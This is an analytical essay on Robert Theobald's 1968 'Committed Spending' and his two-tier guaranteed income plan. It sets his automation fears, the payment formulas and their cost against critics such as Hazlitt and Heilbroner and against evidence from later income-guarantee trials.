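# Robert Theobald's "Committed Spending" (1968) and income guarantees above a basic minimum

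## Theobald, the fear of automation, and the book

The economist Robert Theobald edited *Committed Spending: A Route to Economic Security*, a collection of essays on income guarantees that Doubleday published in 1968. Theobald believed that computers would leave large numbers of Americans without jobs, and he wanted the federal government to guarantee incomes in two ways. The first, which he called basic economic security, would keep everyone's income from falling below a set level, whether or not they had a job. The second, committed spending, was a further guarantee above that level. An essay in Public i, a community newspaper in Urbana, Illinois, describes committed spending as a payment that keeps up a job loser's former income for up to four years, shrinking over time.

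Theobald (1929–1999) grew up in British India, studied economics at Cambridge and dropped out of graduate school at Harvard. He worked as a private consultant, writer and lecturer. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Robert Theobald*, a tribute after his death, he preferred the label "radical economist" to "futurist". President Nixon proposed a guaranteed income for families in 1969, but Congress never enacted it, so the tribute's claim that Nixon put a modified version of Theobald's guaranteed income into effect is an overstatement.

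Theobald found a wide audience in 1963, when The Nation devoted its entire May 11 issue to his nine-chapter essay. According to the magazine's *This Week in 'Nation' History*, the essay became the book *Free Men and Free Markets* later that year. Theobald argued that economists had always studied how to distribute scarce resources, but that the new problem was abundance. He expected unemployment to rise among the unskilled, older workers, minorities and young people looking for a first job, and wrote that "no conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result." A critic in Partisan Review's *New Radicalism* (1965) called him "an economic popularizer" and his theories intellectual quicksand.

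### From cybernation to a right to income

Theobald's *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964), an essay for the magazine *Liberation*, gives a short version of the argument. It begins by distinguishing automation from cybernation. Theobald used "automation" for the older, less threatening kind of machinery. A block of metal went in at one end of a line of machines and came out at the other as a finished engine block, with no one touching it. But the line was inflexible, which limited how many workers it could replace. Cybernation meant putting a computer in charge of the machinery. Because the computer makes decisions, the system can adapt to different work, and a few people at the controls can run it.

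Theobald thought such systems would soon take over all repetitive tasks in production, mental as well as physical. He repeated an estimate that 10% or even 2% of the labor force might be enough for conventional work, crediting it only to "some authorities." He also thought output could grow almost without limit. He estimated that for eight years the American economy had been able to produce some $60 billion more than it did, and that its capacity was growing by at least another $30 billion a year.

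A shortage of customers, then, was holding production back. Most people get their spending money from a job, so when machines replace workers, businesses lose customers. Income therefore had to come from somewhere other than employment. Theobald asked for an absolute constitutional right to an income large enough to live on with dignity, a right that no agency or court could suspend or limit.

Part of Theobald's argument holds even if the jobs do not disappear. He counted 38 million Americans in chronic poverty, almost a fifth of the population, and a floor under incomes would help them whatever effect computers had on jobs. But his case for permanently separating income from jobs depends on the claim that jobs will disappear, and his evidence for that was weaker. Official unemployment had stayed at around 5.5% or more in the early sixties and had then fallen to 5.1%. Theobald attributed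 the fall to people who had given up looking for work and so were left out of the official count. He put the real number looking for work at about eight million, against 3.6 million in the statistics. But he reached that figure by including part-timers who wanted full-time work and underemployed people in farming and mining districts, and an ordinary shortage of demand also puts people in that position.

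Theobald had already signed a memorandum making a similar case, which the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Lyndon Johnson that March. The committee's members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington. The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons too destructive to win a war with, and the worldwide demand for human rights. Most of the text concerns cybernation. Its signers added that unemployment causes more unemployment, because people without work can buy little, the goods they would have bought go unmade, and other workers lose their jobs. They wanted every individual and family to have "an adequate income as a matter of right", in place of the existing patchwork of unemployment insurance and relief.

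The memorandum also proposes a transition program that would, each year, train 100,000 additional teachers, build up to a million units of low-cost housing, and spend $2 billion or more on public works. Theobald and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker, would not endorse it. They argued in a footnote that machines would fill any new openings for conventional work, and that the program suited the old economy of scarcity better than the transition to abundance. The signers' own estimates give this objection some support. They expected each $1 billion of public works to create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so $2 billion would have employed at most 400,000 of the more than eight million people they counted as wanting work.

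Lee White, an aide to Johnson, replied on April 6, promising "thoughtful consideration" and pointing out that the President had asked Congress for a commission on technology and the economy. That commission reported in 1966 and attributed the high unemployment of the preceding years to weak demand, not to an acceleration of technology. *To get the whole world out of bed*, an essay in the conservative quarterly *Modern Age*, described the memorandum as a fantasy, though an important one, plausible enough to change many people's thinking.

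Plenty of people in the 1960s wanted an income guarantee without believing that jobs were about to vanish. Most of their plans used a negative income tax, a payment through the tax system that covers part of the gap between a household's income and a set level. Comparing the proposals for the Library of Congress, Peel (1967), in *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals*, began with the economist Milton Friedman's. For a family of four his illustrative rule was:

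payment = 50% × ($3,000 − income)

A family with no income gets $1,500. If it earns $2,000, it gets $500 and ends up with $2,500. The payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a 50% withdrawal rate) and stops when earnings reach $3,000.

Theobald wanted the government to fill the whole gap. Peel attributed this difference between Theobald and Friedman to Theobald's premise. Friedman was designing relief for a poor minority in an economy that still had jobs, so it mattered that families gained by working. Theobald expected few jobs to be available, so he saw little value in a strong incentive to take one. He saw the guaranteed income as a central feature of the coming society, and he insisted on an absolute right to it because he feared that a government with discretion over everyone's income could become tyrannical.

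### The book and its editions

*Committed Spending* followed an earlier collection that Theobald edited, *The Guaranteed Income: Next Step in Socioeconomic Evolution?* (1966), which came out in Japanese and Spanish in 1968 and in Italian in 1972. Henry Hazlitt, an opponent of income guarantees writing for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, used cost estimates from a contributor to "the Theobald symposium" when he asked what a guarantee would cost taxpayers.

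Theobald told a congressional hearing on June 25, 1968 that he had edited *Committed Spending* and that it would appear on July 24. The book has 254 pages plus 18 of front matter and belongs to Doubleday's Anchor Books series, according to Open Library's catalogue record, *Committed spending* (1968). A second revised edition came out in 1972 as *Middle Class Support*, according to a separate Open Library record. Greenwood Press's 1978 reprint used the original title.

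The catalogues are less help with the book's contents. EconBiz's entry for *Committed Spending* (1968), from a German economics library, lists only Theobald by name. The German librarians assigned subject headings that include wage guarantees, unemployment relief, living standards and technical progress. None of the catalogue records gives the other contributors' names or subjects. The account of the two payments given here rests on Theobald's testimony, his other writings and other people's summaries of his plan, not on the text of the book.

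The idea of a second guarantee predates the title "Committed Spending." In 1965 the critic in Partisan Review objected to a "guaranteed income of the middle classes" in Theobald's scheme. The critic argued that the payments would push up prices and make the poor poor again, that the government would then have to raise the floor, and that the middle-class guarantee would rise with it, so that demand kept escalating. This complaint, the German subject headings and the 1972 title all suggest that committed spending was a protection for people who had been earning a decent living, rather than pay for socially useful activity, as later writers have sometimes described it.

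### What happened to the jobs

Employment rose instead, almost at once. The official unemployment rate averaged 5.2% in 1964 and 3.6% in 1968, the year of *Committed Spending*. It was 3.4% the following March, when the Ripon Society (1969), a group of liberal Republicans, carried an item on Theobald's argument under the heading "The Job Scarcity". Spending on the Vietnam War accounts for some of the fall, and the Triple Revolution signers had warned that military budgets were hiding unemployment. But employment kept growing after the war ended. About 76 million Americans had jobs in 1968, and more than 160 million did in the mid-2020s. Although the signers had expected no significant job creation in the private sector, private payrolls grew from fewer than 50 million people in 1964 to more than 130 million by the mid-2020s.

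For a tenth of the labor force to produce the same goods, as the 10% estimate supposed, output per hour would have to rise tenfold. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution reported productivity growth a little above 3.5% a year for 1961 to 1963, and at 3.5% a tenfold rise takes about 67 years. The 2% figure requires a fiftyfold rise, which would take about 114 years. Both calculations assume that people never buy more than they did in 1964. The signers expected productivity growth to speed up, but it slowed in the 1970s.

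Theobald was closer to right about people who stop looking for work. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 in the labor force fell from about 97% in the mid-1960s to about 89% in the 2020s. Economists disagree about how much of this decline automation caused, and for decades the number of women taking jobs more than made up for it.

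## How the two guaranteed payments were meant to work

Theobald published exact amounts for basic economic security, which Peel set out in the Library of Congress comparison. Every citizen would qualify, and so would anyone who had lived in the United States for five consecutive years. Theobald first set the guarantee at $1,000 a year for each adult and $600 for each child, then later raised it to $1,050 and $650. At the higher rates, a couple with two children would be guaranteed $3,400 a year. The government would pay weekly and recalculate the entitlement annually from total income for the year.

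Theobald's plan turns tax exemptions, the portions of income on which a household owes no tax, into guaranteed amounts. He held that exemptions had once protected the income people need for a reasonable standard of living, until Second World War taxes and then inflation eroded them. He wanted to raise them again and have the government pay the full difference to anyone whose income fell below them. He apparently thought it practical to make the payments through the tax system, but he did not insist on it.

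Theobald considered these rates bare subsistence. For a family of four, $3,400 was almost exactly the official poverty line in 1967. A person living alone would have received $1,050, well below the poverty line of about $1,700, because amounts per head don't account for costs like rent and heating that one person can't share. For this reason, the economist Robert Lampman thought exemptions were a poor yardstick that short-changed small families and favored very large ones. Theobald wanted a simple schedule until the system was working. Once payments rose above subsistence, he was open to smaller amounts after the second or third child, and to amounts that varied with children's ages and where people lived.

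He also wanted the guarantee to grow by at least 5% a year, to keep up with inflation and productivity. That minimum would have been too low to match even inflation, because it would have raised payments by 63% between 1968 and 1978, while American consumer prices rose by about 87%.

### The premium on earnings

If the government did nothing except fill the gap, a family below the guarantee would gain nothing by earning. Theobald therefore added a premium on private income, meaning income from ordinary paid work or from assets, and used 10% as an illustration. According to Peel, he did so to win acceptance for the scheme and for the sake of equity. Write G for the guarantee and Y for private income. As long as Y is below G:

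payment = (G − Y) + 0.1Y = G − 0.9Y

total income = Y + payment = G + 0.1Y

The couple with two children gets $3,400 if it has no other income. If it earns $2,000, the government pays $1,400 to bring it up to $3,400, plus a $200 premium. The family ends up with $3,600, which is $200 more than if it had earned nothing. Each dollar earned cuts the payment by 90 cents, a withdrawal rate of 90%. At the 1968 federal minimum wage of $1.60 an hour, the family would keep 16 cents for each hour worked.

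Strict public assistance, which reduced benefits by a dollar for every dollar earned, was only a little harsher than Theobald's plan. Congress had just relaxed that rule in the 1967 Social Security Amendments, which let families on the main welfare program keep the first $30 of monthly earnings and a third of the rest. A mother earning $100 a month would have kept about $53 under the new rules and $10 under Theobald's, though his guarantee was higher than most states' welfare payments.

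The formula causes problems once Y passes G. If the premium stops when there is no gap left to fill, a family earning just under $3,400 has almost $3,740 in total and loses about $340 if it earns another dollar. It then has to earn $3,740 to get back to its previous total. If everyone keeps the premium, someone earning $34,000 a year collects $3,400 from the government, as much as a family of four with no other income.

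The sensible fix is to keep reducing the payment by 90 cents per dollar earned until it reaches zero, at $3,400 ÷ 0.9, or about $3,780. This fits Peel's description of the premium as equivalent to a 90% tax on earnings. But the family's tax exemption ends at $3,400, and the lowest income tax rate was 14%. Between $3,400 and $3,780, the family would lose $1.04 for each extra dollar earned, unless the government delayed the income tax until the payment ended. Two other plans that Peel describes, by the economist James Tobin and by Edward Schwartz, brought families into the income tax more gradually. Peel adds that Theobald had come to think some negative income tax plans served the premium's purpose less clumsily.

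Another difficulty is whether to assess people individually or as couples. Theobald wanted a floor under each individual, but the example of the couple pools their income. If one parent in a couple with two children earns $3,400 and the other earns nothing, the family has no gap to fill. If the parents lived apart, the one without earnings could claim $2,350 for one adult and two children. Peel lists "family-splitting" among the problems of negative income tax plans generally, and a plan that fills the whole gap gives couples more reason to separate. Assessing spouses separately would remove that incentive, but it would also pay $1,050 a year to the non-earning spouse of every well-paid worker.

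### The comparison with Friedman

Friedman's plan pays a family of four much less and takes back less of what it earns. At his 50% withdrawal rate, earning $2,000 leaves the family $1,000 better off, against $200 under Theobald's plan. The later version of Schwartz's plan makes a useful third case, because its guarantee of $3,200 is close to Theobald's and its withdrawal rate is the same as Friedman's. These are the total incomes of a family of four under each plan, before any income tax:

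| Family's earnings | Theobald | Friedman | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,400 | $1,500 | $3,200 |
| $1,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 | $3,700 |
| $2,000 | $3,600 | $2,500 | $4,200 |
| $3,000 | $3,700 | $3,000 | $4,700 |
| Payment ends at earnings of | about $3,780 | $3,000 | $6,400 |

A poor family has more money under Theobald's plan than under Friedman's at every level of earnings in the table, but it loses most of the gain from working. Payments end when earnings reach the guarantee divided by the withdrawal rate, so a government that wants a decent guarantee and a low withdrawal rate has to keep paying people well above the guarantee, as Schwartz's plan does up to $6,400.

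Friedman's formula is even more constrained, because a single percentage sets both the share of the gap that the government fills and the rate at which it withdraws payments as income rises. At 100%, the formula would produce Theobald's plan without the premium. Friedman thought 50% was the highest feasible figure. He conceded that his plan would reduce the incentive to work, but argued that it would do so less than plans that filled the whole gap.

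### Committed spending

Theobald's second guarantee was for people with more income to lose. A column in Public i, written during the credit crisis of the late 2000s, describes its rules. The account is secondhand, was written forty years after the book, and misspells Theobald's name, so some details may be inaccurate.

A worker who loses a job receives the payment for up to four years. It starts at the worker's average wage or salary over the previous three years, then declines by a percentage over time. By the end, the worker should have found another job or some other private income, perhaps after retraining. If not, the worker receives basic economic security instead.

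The columnist does not specify a ceiling on the payment, the percentages by which it would decline, how long someone must have worked to qualify, or what happens when the worker takes a new job at lower pay. The columnist also does not explain how the two guarantees fit together. The simplest arrangement would count committed spending as income when calculating the basic payment, so that the basic payment would start only once committed spending had dropped below the guaranteed minimum.

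The name presumably refers to spending a household has already committed to. The columnist lists rent or mortgage, food, health, utilities and transportation, and describes the aim as letting people meet most of these obligations without radically changing how they live. Suppose a couple with two children has one earner, who makes $8,000, about the median family income in 1967. With only the floor, losing that job would cut the family's income by 57%. After mortgage payments of $125 a month, they would have $1,900 a year for everything else. Committed spending would instead start at $8,000. The schedule for reducing it is missing, but if it fell in a straight line to the floor over four years, which is only a guess, the family would receive $22,800 in all, compared with $13,600 from the floor.

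The floor was low, and Theobald expected it to gradually replace Social Security, unemployment compensation, public assistance, stamp plans and housing subsidies. Both features made a second payment more necessary. Unemployment compensation averaged roughly $40 a week in the late 1960s, while the floor for a single adult comes to $20 a week. With only the floor, a single worker who lost a job would have been worse off than under the existing system, at least for the six months or so that benefits usually lasted.

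Calendar-year accounting causes another problem. If the family's earner loses the $8,000 job at the end of June, the family has already made $4,000 that year. That is over the guarantee, so the family would qualify for nothing until January, though its mortgage is still due every month. A payment triggered by the job loss avoids the wait.

Theobald's worry about a shortage of customers is another reason for guarantees above the basic minimum, since middle-income families do a large share of the buying. If thousands of them dropped to subsistence at once, shops and builders would lose customers, and forced house sales would lower the value of their neighbors' homes. A basic minimum alone would slow this spiral but not stop it.

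Neither guarantee required any useful activity in return. The columnist mentions no such condition for committed spending, and reports that Theobald would have offered a slightly altered version to people who gave up their jobs by choice. They could use it to study, start a business, or rest and rethink their lives. Theobald's wording of the absolute right to an income, which Peel quotes, is stronger evidence. It protects "any payments ensured by these guarantees", and the plural suggests that he meant both payments. If officials could stop committed spending because someone was not doing enough for the community, they would have the power he wanted to rule out.

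Separately from the two guaranteed payments, Theobald proposed paying people to study. His 1964 essay called for a "student salary" for everyone attending school or university, starting perhaps at age 14 and rising with age. He argued that a student was working "at least as relevantly as the man in the factory". The salary would show young people that society valued them, and by accepting it they would recognize an obligation in return.

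### What the guarantees would cost

Peel gives no cost for Theobald's floor, but estimates for similar plans allow a rough one. Lampman considered a plan to pay families half of the gap between their income and a poverty standard of $3,000 for four people, which would have cost about $8 billion in 1964. Filling the whole gap would have cost $16 billion, and Theobald's higher guarantee and his premium would have added more. The government could have saved what it spent on the public assistance that the floor would replace, which Tobin put at more than $5 billion a year. The net cost would then have been at least $11 billion or so, which was under 2% of GDP, if nobody worked less because of the payment.

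Costs rise steeply with the floor, because each poor family receives more and families above the old floor become eligible. Schwartz roughly estimated the annual cost at $11 billion for a guarantee of $3,000, $23 billion for about $4,000, and $38 billion for $5,000. The $5,000 guarantee is two-thirds higher than the $3,000 one but costs more than three times as much. Theobald hoped to move beyond subsistence, so the cheap version of his floor was only a starting point.

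An income floor would take a much smaller share of GDP now than in 1967. Paying $16,000 for each adult and $8,000 for each child, with a 50% withdrawal rate, would have cost about $784 billion net in 2024, or 2.67% of GDP. The same floor, adjusted for inflation, would have taken 9.35% of GDP in 1967. This floor is considerably more generous than Theobald's. A couple with two children would get $48,000 if they had no other income, and some payment until their other income reached $96,000. Theobald's $3,400 is worth a little over $30,000 at 2024 prices, and his 90% withdrawal rate would have ended the payments once other income rose slightly above that amount.

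The cost of committed spending is harder to estimate without the rate of decline, but the labor market of the time sets a rough limit. In an average week of 1968, a little over a million Americans were out of work because they had lost a job. Paying each of them $6,000 a year, close to the average wage, would have cost roughly $6 billion, some of which would have replaced existing unemployment benefits. The estimate leaves out people who quit and assumes that the payment would not lengthen anyone's time out of work. Most unemployed people then found jobs within a few months, but four years of support might have changed that.

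The estimate also depends on Theobald having been wrong about jobs. If cybernation had displaced as many workers as he expected, most of them would have claimed for the full four years, while fewer and fewer people would have earned taxable wages. The government would have had to tax the profits of automated production instead. The columnist names "social security and/or other tax revenues" as the source of funds but doesn't specify who would pay.

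### Should people who earned more get more?

Under committed spending, a displaced manager who had averaged $20,000 a year would start at $20,000, and a displaced janitor who had averaged $4,000 would start at $4,000, even if the same computer had replaced them both. One argument for treating them differently is that people take on mortgages that suit their pay, and someone who borrowed prudently on a steady salary hasn't done anything wrong when the salary disappears. Another is that if new machinery makes the whole country richer, the workers it displaces bear a loss for everyone else's benefit, and compensation normally rises with the size of the loss.

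There is also a political reason for the second guarantee. Middle-income taxpayers would pay for much of the floor but rarely expect to need it, and a second guarantee would give them something to lose if Congress cut the program. The 1972 title, *Middle Class Support*, is at least consistent with an appeal to these taxpayers.

The most awkward objection to committed spending comes from Theobald's own principles. He thought poverty should be the prime criterion for distributing public money, as Peel reports, and he objected to programs that depended on Congress passing laws for special groups. Committed spending sends the largest checks to people who are not poor, and it serves the special group of people who recently had good jobs. It also bases four years of government payments on a person's last wage, which is odd for someone who wanted to separate income from jobs. Friedman would have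 had a simpler objection, since he wanted public money to go to people because they were poor and hoped to abolish even ordinary unemployment insurance.

Committed spending would also have reproduced the labor market's unfairness. In the 1964 essay, Theobald reported that unemployment among Black teenagers had reached 27% in 1963, and that Black unemployment was regularly more than twice the white rate at every level of education. He expected that many young people would never hold an ordinary job. Someone with no job to lose would get nothing from the second guarantee, and someone in and out of work would have a low three-year average.

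Committed spending might add nothing even for a worker with a steady job. For example, a worker who averaged $3,000 and supported a spouse and two children would start at $3,000, which is less than the $3,400 floor.

These objections count for less because the payment shrinks and then stops. A family that has had four years to sell a house or find cheaper rent can no longer claim to be trapped by its old commitments. The lack of a ceiling on the payment is harder to defend. An executive on $50,000 would start with almost fifteen times the floor for a family of four, and few people would call all of that a fixed commitment. If Social Security taxes paid for the scheme, the executive would not have contributed in proportion, because in 1968 those taxes applied only to the first $7,800 of a person's wages. The version for people who quit is also harder to justify as fair. Insurance normally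 covers losses that people do not choose, and a worker who stays in a dull job could reasonably ask why they should pay for a colleague to rest at close to full salary.

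## Idleness, useful activity and the evidence

Henry Hazlitt expected an income guarantee to put Americans out of work far faster than computers would. He testified alongside Theobald before Congress's Joint Economic Committee on June 25, 1968. He had already set out his objections at length in *Income Without Work*, a 1966 article for the Foundation for Economic Education.

Hazlitt's main example is a married man with two children who earns $2,500 a year from unpleasant, irregular work. The government guarantees his family $3,130, the poverty line at the time, so it sends him a check for $630. He soon realizes that he could quit and collect the whole $3,130. Theobald's 10% premium on earnings changes this only slightly. Under Theobald's $3,400 guarantee, the family would have $3,650 if the man worked and $3,400 if he didn't, so a year's work would add $250 to their income. If he quit, the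 government's payment would rise from $1,150 to $3,400.

People who earn slightly more than the guarantee might quit too. Hazlitt imagined a man who earns $3,500 and finds that his neighbor has spent the year fishing and watching television on $3,130. The man earning $3,500 costs the government nothing until he stops working, so cost estimates that assume everyone keeps their job are too low.

Hazlitt then asked who would do the unpleasant jobs, and he found support in Theobald's own 1966 collection. In it, William Vogt observed that employers already struggled to find people to wash cars, cut brush and carry bags at stations. Vogt thought that people who expect everyone to want to work "seem to have lived sheltered lives." Employers could offer more money, but small raises would achieve little under Theobald's 90% withdrawal rate.

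However, even if the poorest fifth of the population had all stopped working, the direct loss would have been less than 5% of national income, because they received only 4.7% of total income, as Theobald reported in the 1964 essay. Hazlitt's argument holds only if many people with higher incomes also quit, or work less because of the higher taxes.

Hazlitt also predicted widespread fraud. Supporters of the guarantee disliked the means test, in which officials examine each applicant's resources, and hoped that a tax return could replace it. Hazlitt answered that the tax authorities could check only a sample of returns and had little reason to pick small ones, and that stopping the cheating would require the same case-by-case inspections the reformers wanted to abolish. An experiment in Gary, Indiana, later gave him some support. Researchers there compared families' reports with official earnings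 records and found that families receiving payments left out more of their earnings than the comparison group did. A 90% withdrawal rate makes underreporting especially tempting, since a family below the guarantee gains 90 cents for each dollar it hides.

He doubted supporters' promise that the guarantee would replace other programs. People had made the same promise about unemployment insurance and Social Security in the 1930s, yet public assistance grew from $657 million in 1936 to $4,736 million in 1963. Inflation and population growth explain a good part of that increase, but real spending per person still more than doubled.

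One of Hazlitt's objections holds even if Theobald was right about machines. If they halve the work that needs doing, everyone could work mornings only, so half the population shouldn't have to work forty hours a week to support the other half. Theobald's 1964 essay suggests an answer. He thought that anyone competing with the new machines would need at least a high school diploma, and that as many as 30% of students would leave school without one. People can't share the remaining work equally if many of them are unable to do it. But Vogt's unfilled jobs for porters and car washers weaken this answer, because they required no diploma.

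Hazlitt also denied that anyone could break the link between jobs and income, because real income consists of goods and somebody has to produce them. This is true of the economy as a whole, but many people already had incomes without jobs, from shares, bonds and land. If machines produced most goods, more of the national income would go to their owners, and Theobald's proposal was about how to share that income.

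### Jobs and useful work

At the hearing, Theobald conceded that a guaranteed income would somewhat weaken the incentive to work. He pointed out that existing welfare cut benefits by a dollar for each dollar earned, and he argued that there was plenty of useful work to do even though jobs were scarce.

The comparison with welfare supports Theobald's plan only for people who were already on welfare. The low-paid married man in Hazlitt's example generally couldn't get federally supported assistance, so he kept almost all of each extra dollar he earned, whereas under Theobald's plan he would have kept ten cents.

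Theobald made a better argument in the 1964 essay, that existing aid made it risky to go back to work. An older worker who took a job could upset his Social Security status. In most states, a worker in his prime had to change his material circumstances so drastically to qualify for relief that he found the change hard to reverse. With an unconditional guarantee, someone could try a job, lose it, and return to the same income without proving destitution again. That would remove one deterrent to working, even if the family kept little of the pay.

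Theobald's distinction between jobs and work changes what counts as a loss when someone leaves a job. A job is work that somebody will pay for. A woman who leaves a job to look after her father is still working, though she drops out of the employment figures. Theobald also thought many existing jobs were make-work. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had made a similar point in *The Affluent Society* (1958), as Kornbluh recounts in *If The Goods Have Ceased to be Urgent, Where is the Fraud?* (2004). Galbraith argued that society loses little when a worker stops putting pink and maroon enamel on a useless bulge in a car. But the guarantee would mostly tempt people out of the worst-paid jobs, and some of those, such as hospital portering, are useful.

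Theobald expected voluntary useful activity to come from several sources. One was the student salary he had proposed in 1964. He didn't give an amount, but roughly 20 million Americans were in high school or college in 1968, so even $1,000 each would have cost about $20 billion a year, more than the roughly $16 billion needed to fill the poverty gap. The salary also depends on attending school or university, so it is closer to a wage than the guaranteed income is.

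Theobald also wanted support for creative work, and he hoped that people with secure incomes would form voluntary producing groups, which he called "consentives", to make the custom goods that automated factories didn't. Because members would already have a guaranteed income, the groups' prices would only need to cover materials and other supplies.

Suppose a chair takes $20 of wood and 20 hours of labor. A workshop paying the 1968 minimum wage of $1.60 an hour would have to charge at least $52, while a consentive could charge $20. Buyers would save money, but a cabinetmaker who made chairs for a living would lose her business to people whose living costs the government paid. The high withdrawal rate would make such low prices more likely. If the consentive charged $52, members with incomes below the guarantee would keep only about $3 of the extra $32, so their main reason for making chairs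 would have to be enjoyment.

### Public jobs and the argument with Heilbroner

If useful work is plentiful, the government could hire people to do it. In 1966 the federal commission on automation recommended that the government act as employer of last resort, offering a public job to people who can't find any other. The commission also supported a form of guaranteed income. Public jobs have an advantage over Theobald's plan because they produce something in return for the money, and the government can assign people to work that few would volunteer for.

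Theobald expected machines to take over the new jobs, as with the public works in the Triple Revolution memorandum. In the 1964 essay he also called the guaranteed income the only practical way to preserve individual freedom, because it lets people decide for themselves what to do. An official who hands out jobs decides which activities are useful, and can dismiss people who disagree. This is a good argument against making a public job the only alternative to poverty, but a weak one against offering jobs on top of a guaranteed income, since anyone who disliked the job could turn it down.

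The economist Robert Heilbroner also expected that public jobs would eventually be needed. In March 1966 he reviewed Theobald's work together with *The Shape of Automation* by Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research. Replying to letters from both men in The New York Review of Books that May, Heilbroner wrote that workers displaced from farms and factories had moved into services, where automation had been slow. He guessed that machines would soon replace service workers just as effectively. The solutions would then be public jobs, shorter hours and earlier retirement, or a mixture of these.

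Simon disagreed in the same issue of The New York Review of Books. He accepted that workers had left agriculture and manufacturing, but denied that technology had, on balance, pushed them out of the labor market. The critic in Partisan Review had also doubted that machines would take over services, which he considered harder to automate than "Yo-Yos and bottle caps."

Simon predicted that the average family would earn $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. According to *Automation Anxiety* (2013), Heilbroner extended the same 3% growth rate to get $56,000 by 2025 and $224,000 a century after he was writing. He also expected trouble because he found it hard to believe that people would go on wanting more at such incomes. Incomes grew too slowly to test that belief. In the mid-2020s the average American family had about half of Simon's $28,000, after adjusting for inflation.

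Theobald (1966) accused Heilbroner of trying to hold two positions at once. In 1963 Heilbroner had mocked the guaranteed income as a "Magic Rejuvenation Pill". He then backed the Triple Revolution memorandum, which Theobald described as joining the guaranteed income's welcoming committee, but now accepted the idea only in the long run. Theobald believed there was no time to wait, and that children then in Head Start, the federal preschool program, would go to college in a startlingly different economy.

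Heilbroner replied that they disagreed about timing. He expected demand to reach a ceiling in 50 to 75 years, or between 2016 and 2041. He was clearly right about the preschoolers, since a four-year-old in 1966 reached college age in 1980, by which time the American economy had added about 26 million jobs.

Heilbroner also supported guaranteeing incomes for the poor immediately, but thought that extending the guarantee further would seriously damage the market system. He wrote that Theobald had "always been irresponsibly vague" on this question. Heilbroner didn't mention committed spending, but his objection applies more to it than to the basic minimum, because committed spending would guarantee incomes well above poverty.

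### Fromm on laziness

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm (1966) argued in *The Psychological Aspects of the Guaranteed Income*, his essay for Theobald's 1966 collection, that people are not naturally lazy and that inactivity makes them suffer. He thought they might enjoy a month or two without work, but most would then beg for something to do, even without pay. He expected abuse of the guarantee to fade, just as people given unlimited free sweets would stop overeating after a few weeks.

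Theobald's evidence is mixed. He was right that people put enormous effort into sports and hobbies for no money, but they choose those activities because they enjoy them. He also cited the Hawthorne studies at a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where women became more productive after joining an experiment. He attributed this to their interest in the experiment, but the researchers had also changed how they paid the women, so money may have played a part. His example from Fromm supports Hazlitt. Fromm wrote that the carpenter in a preindustrial society worked until he had earned his customary standard of living and refused to do more. If people stop working once they have enough, a guaranteed income that provides enough might lead them to stop sooner.

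Fromm knew that the case was unfinished and called for systematic research on laziness as a disease. He thought that many people in modern societies were bored without realizing it and longed to be idle, and that work would have to become interesting enough to compete with idleness. He also worried about people's endless appetite for buying things, and thought the guarantee would achieve much less unless they wanted fewer private goods and had better public services.

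Fromm thought the best reason for a guaranteed income was freedom, because people could refuse bad working conditions, learn a new occupation or leave a marriage without fear of going hungry. But he argued that someone on $15,000 a year may be just as afraid of losing that salary as a poor person is of hunger, so a subsistence guarantee would do little for the freedom of the middle class. This is an argument for committed spending, though Fromm preferred to supplement the guarantee with free necessities, starting with bread.

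### What happened when people got the money

The federal government began testing the question in 1968, and *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2024) lists the sites. Researchers started with mostly urban two-parent families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, then added single parents in Gary and rural families in North Carolina and Iowa. A much larger trial followed in Seattle and Denver. In each trial, researchers compared families who received a negative income tax with similar families who didn't, mainly to see how much less the recipients worked.

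Before the full results were available, Donald Rumsfeld, who ran the federal antipoverty office, told reporters in February 1970 that recipients in New Jersey were not working less and might even be working more, as Kornbluh describes. He was defending Nixon's plan for a guaranteed family income. The full results showed that people did work less, but the reduction was far smaller than the mass idleness Hazlitt had predicted.

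Canada ran a similar trial, Mincome, in Manitoba in the 1970s. More recent trials have mostly used fixed payments that don't shrink as people earn more. OpenResearch, an American nonprofit, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month and compared them with 2,000 who got $50 a month. A German trial, whose results came out in 2025, paid €1,200 a month to about 120 people who lived alone. Finland's trial covered 2,000 unemployed people.

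| Trial | Payment | Withdrawal rate | Effect on paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1968 | Guarantee of 50% to 140% of the poverty line, mostly for 3 to 5 years | 30% to 80% | Hours down about 5% for husbands, 13% for single mothers, 21% for wives |
| Mincome, 1970s | Guarantee of C$3,800 to C$5,800 for a family of four, for 3 years | 35% to 75% | Hours down about 1% for men, 3% for wives, 5% for single women |
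| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for 2 years | None | About 6 more days of work over a year |
| OpenResearch, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for 3 years | None | About 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for 3 years | None | No clear change from about 40 hours a week |

The American percentages come from the economist Philip Robins, who pooled the four trials. The figure for wives looks large because many of them worked few hours to begin with; the fall was a little over two hours a week. *Basic income*, an archived Wikipedia article, puts the overall fall in the American and Canadian trials at about 5%, with larger falls where the payments were more generous. Some families hid earnings, so the true reductions were probably smaller than those measured from their reports.

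The German result may not conflict with OpenResearch's, although it sounds better. If weekly hours vary by ten or so from one person to the next, a trial with about 120 recipients can't reliably detect a change smaller than about two hours. The Finnish increase is also hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people partway through the trial.

In Dauphin, a small town in Manitoba, Mincome was open to everyone whose income was low enough. The sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner later found that it reduced the share of people in the labor force by about 11 percentage points. This is a much larger effect than in the common account, repeated in *Basic income*, that only new mothers and teenagers worked significantly less. Calnitsky and Latner attributed nearly a third of the drop to the community setting. People may find it easier to stop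 working when their neighbors can do the same, and trials that scatter payments among strangers don't measure this effect.

### What people did with the time

Teenagers in the New Jersey families were more likely to finish high school, and more students in Dauphin stayed on for their final year. This fits Theobald's hope for students, though neither trial paid them a salary. Many of the American husbands who worked less did so by taking longer to find their next job, and the trials produced little evidence that they found better jobs.

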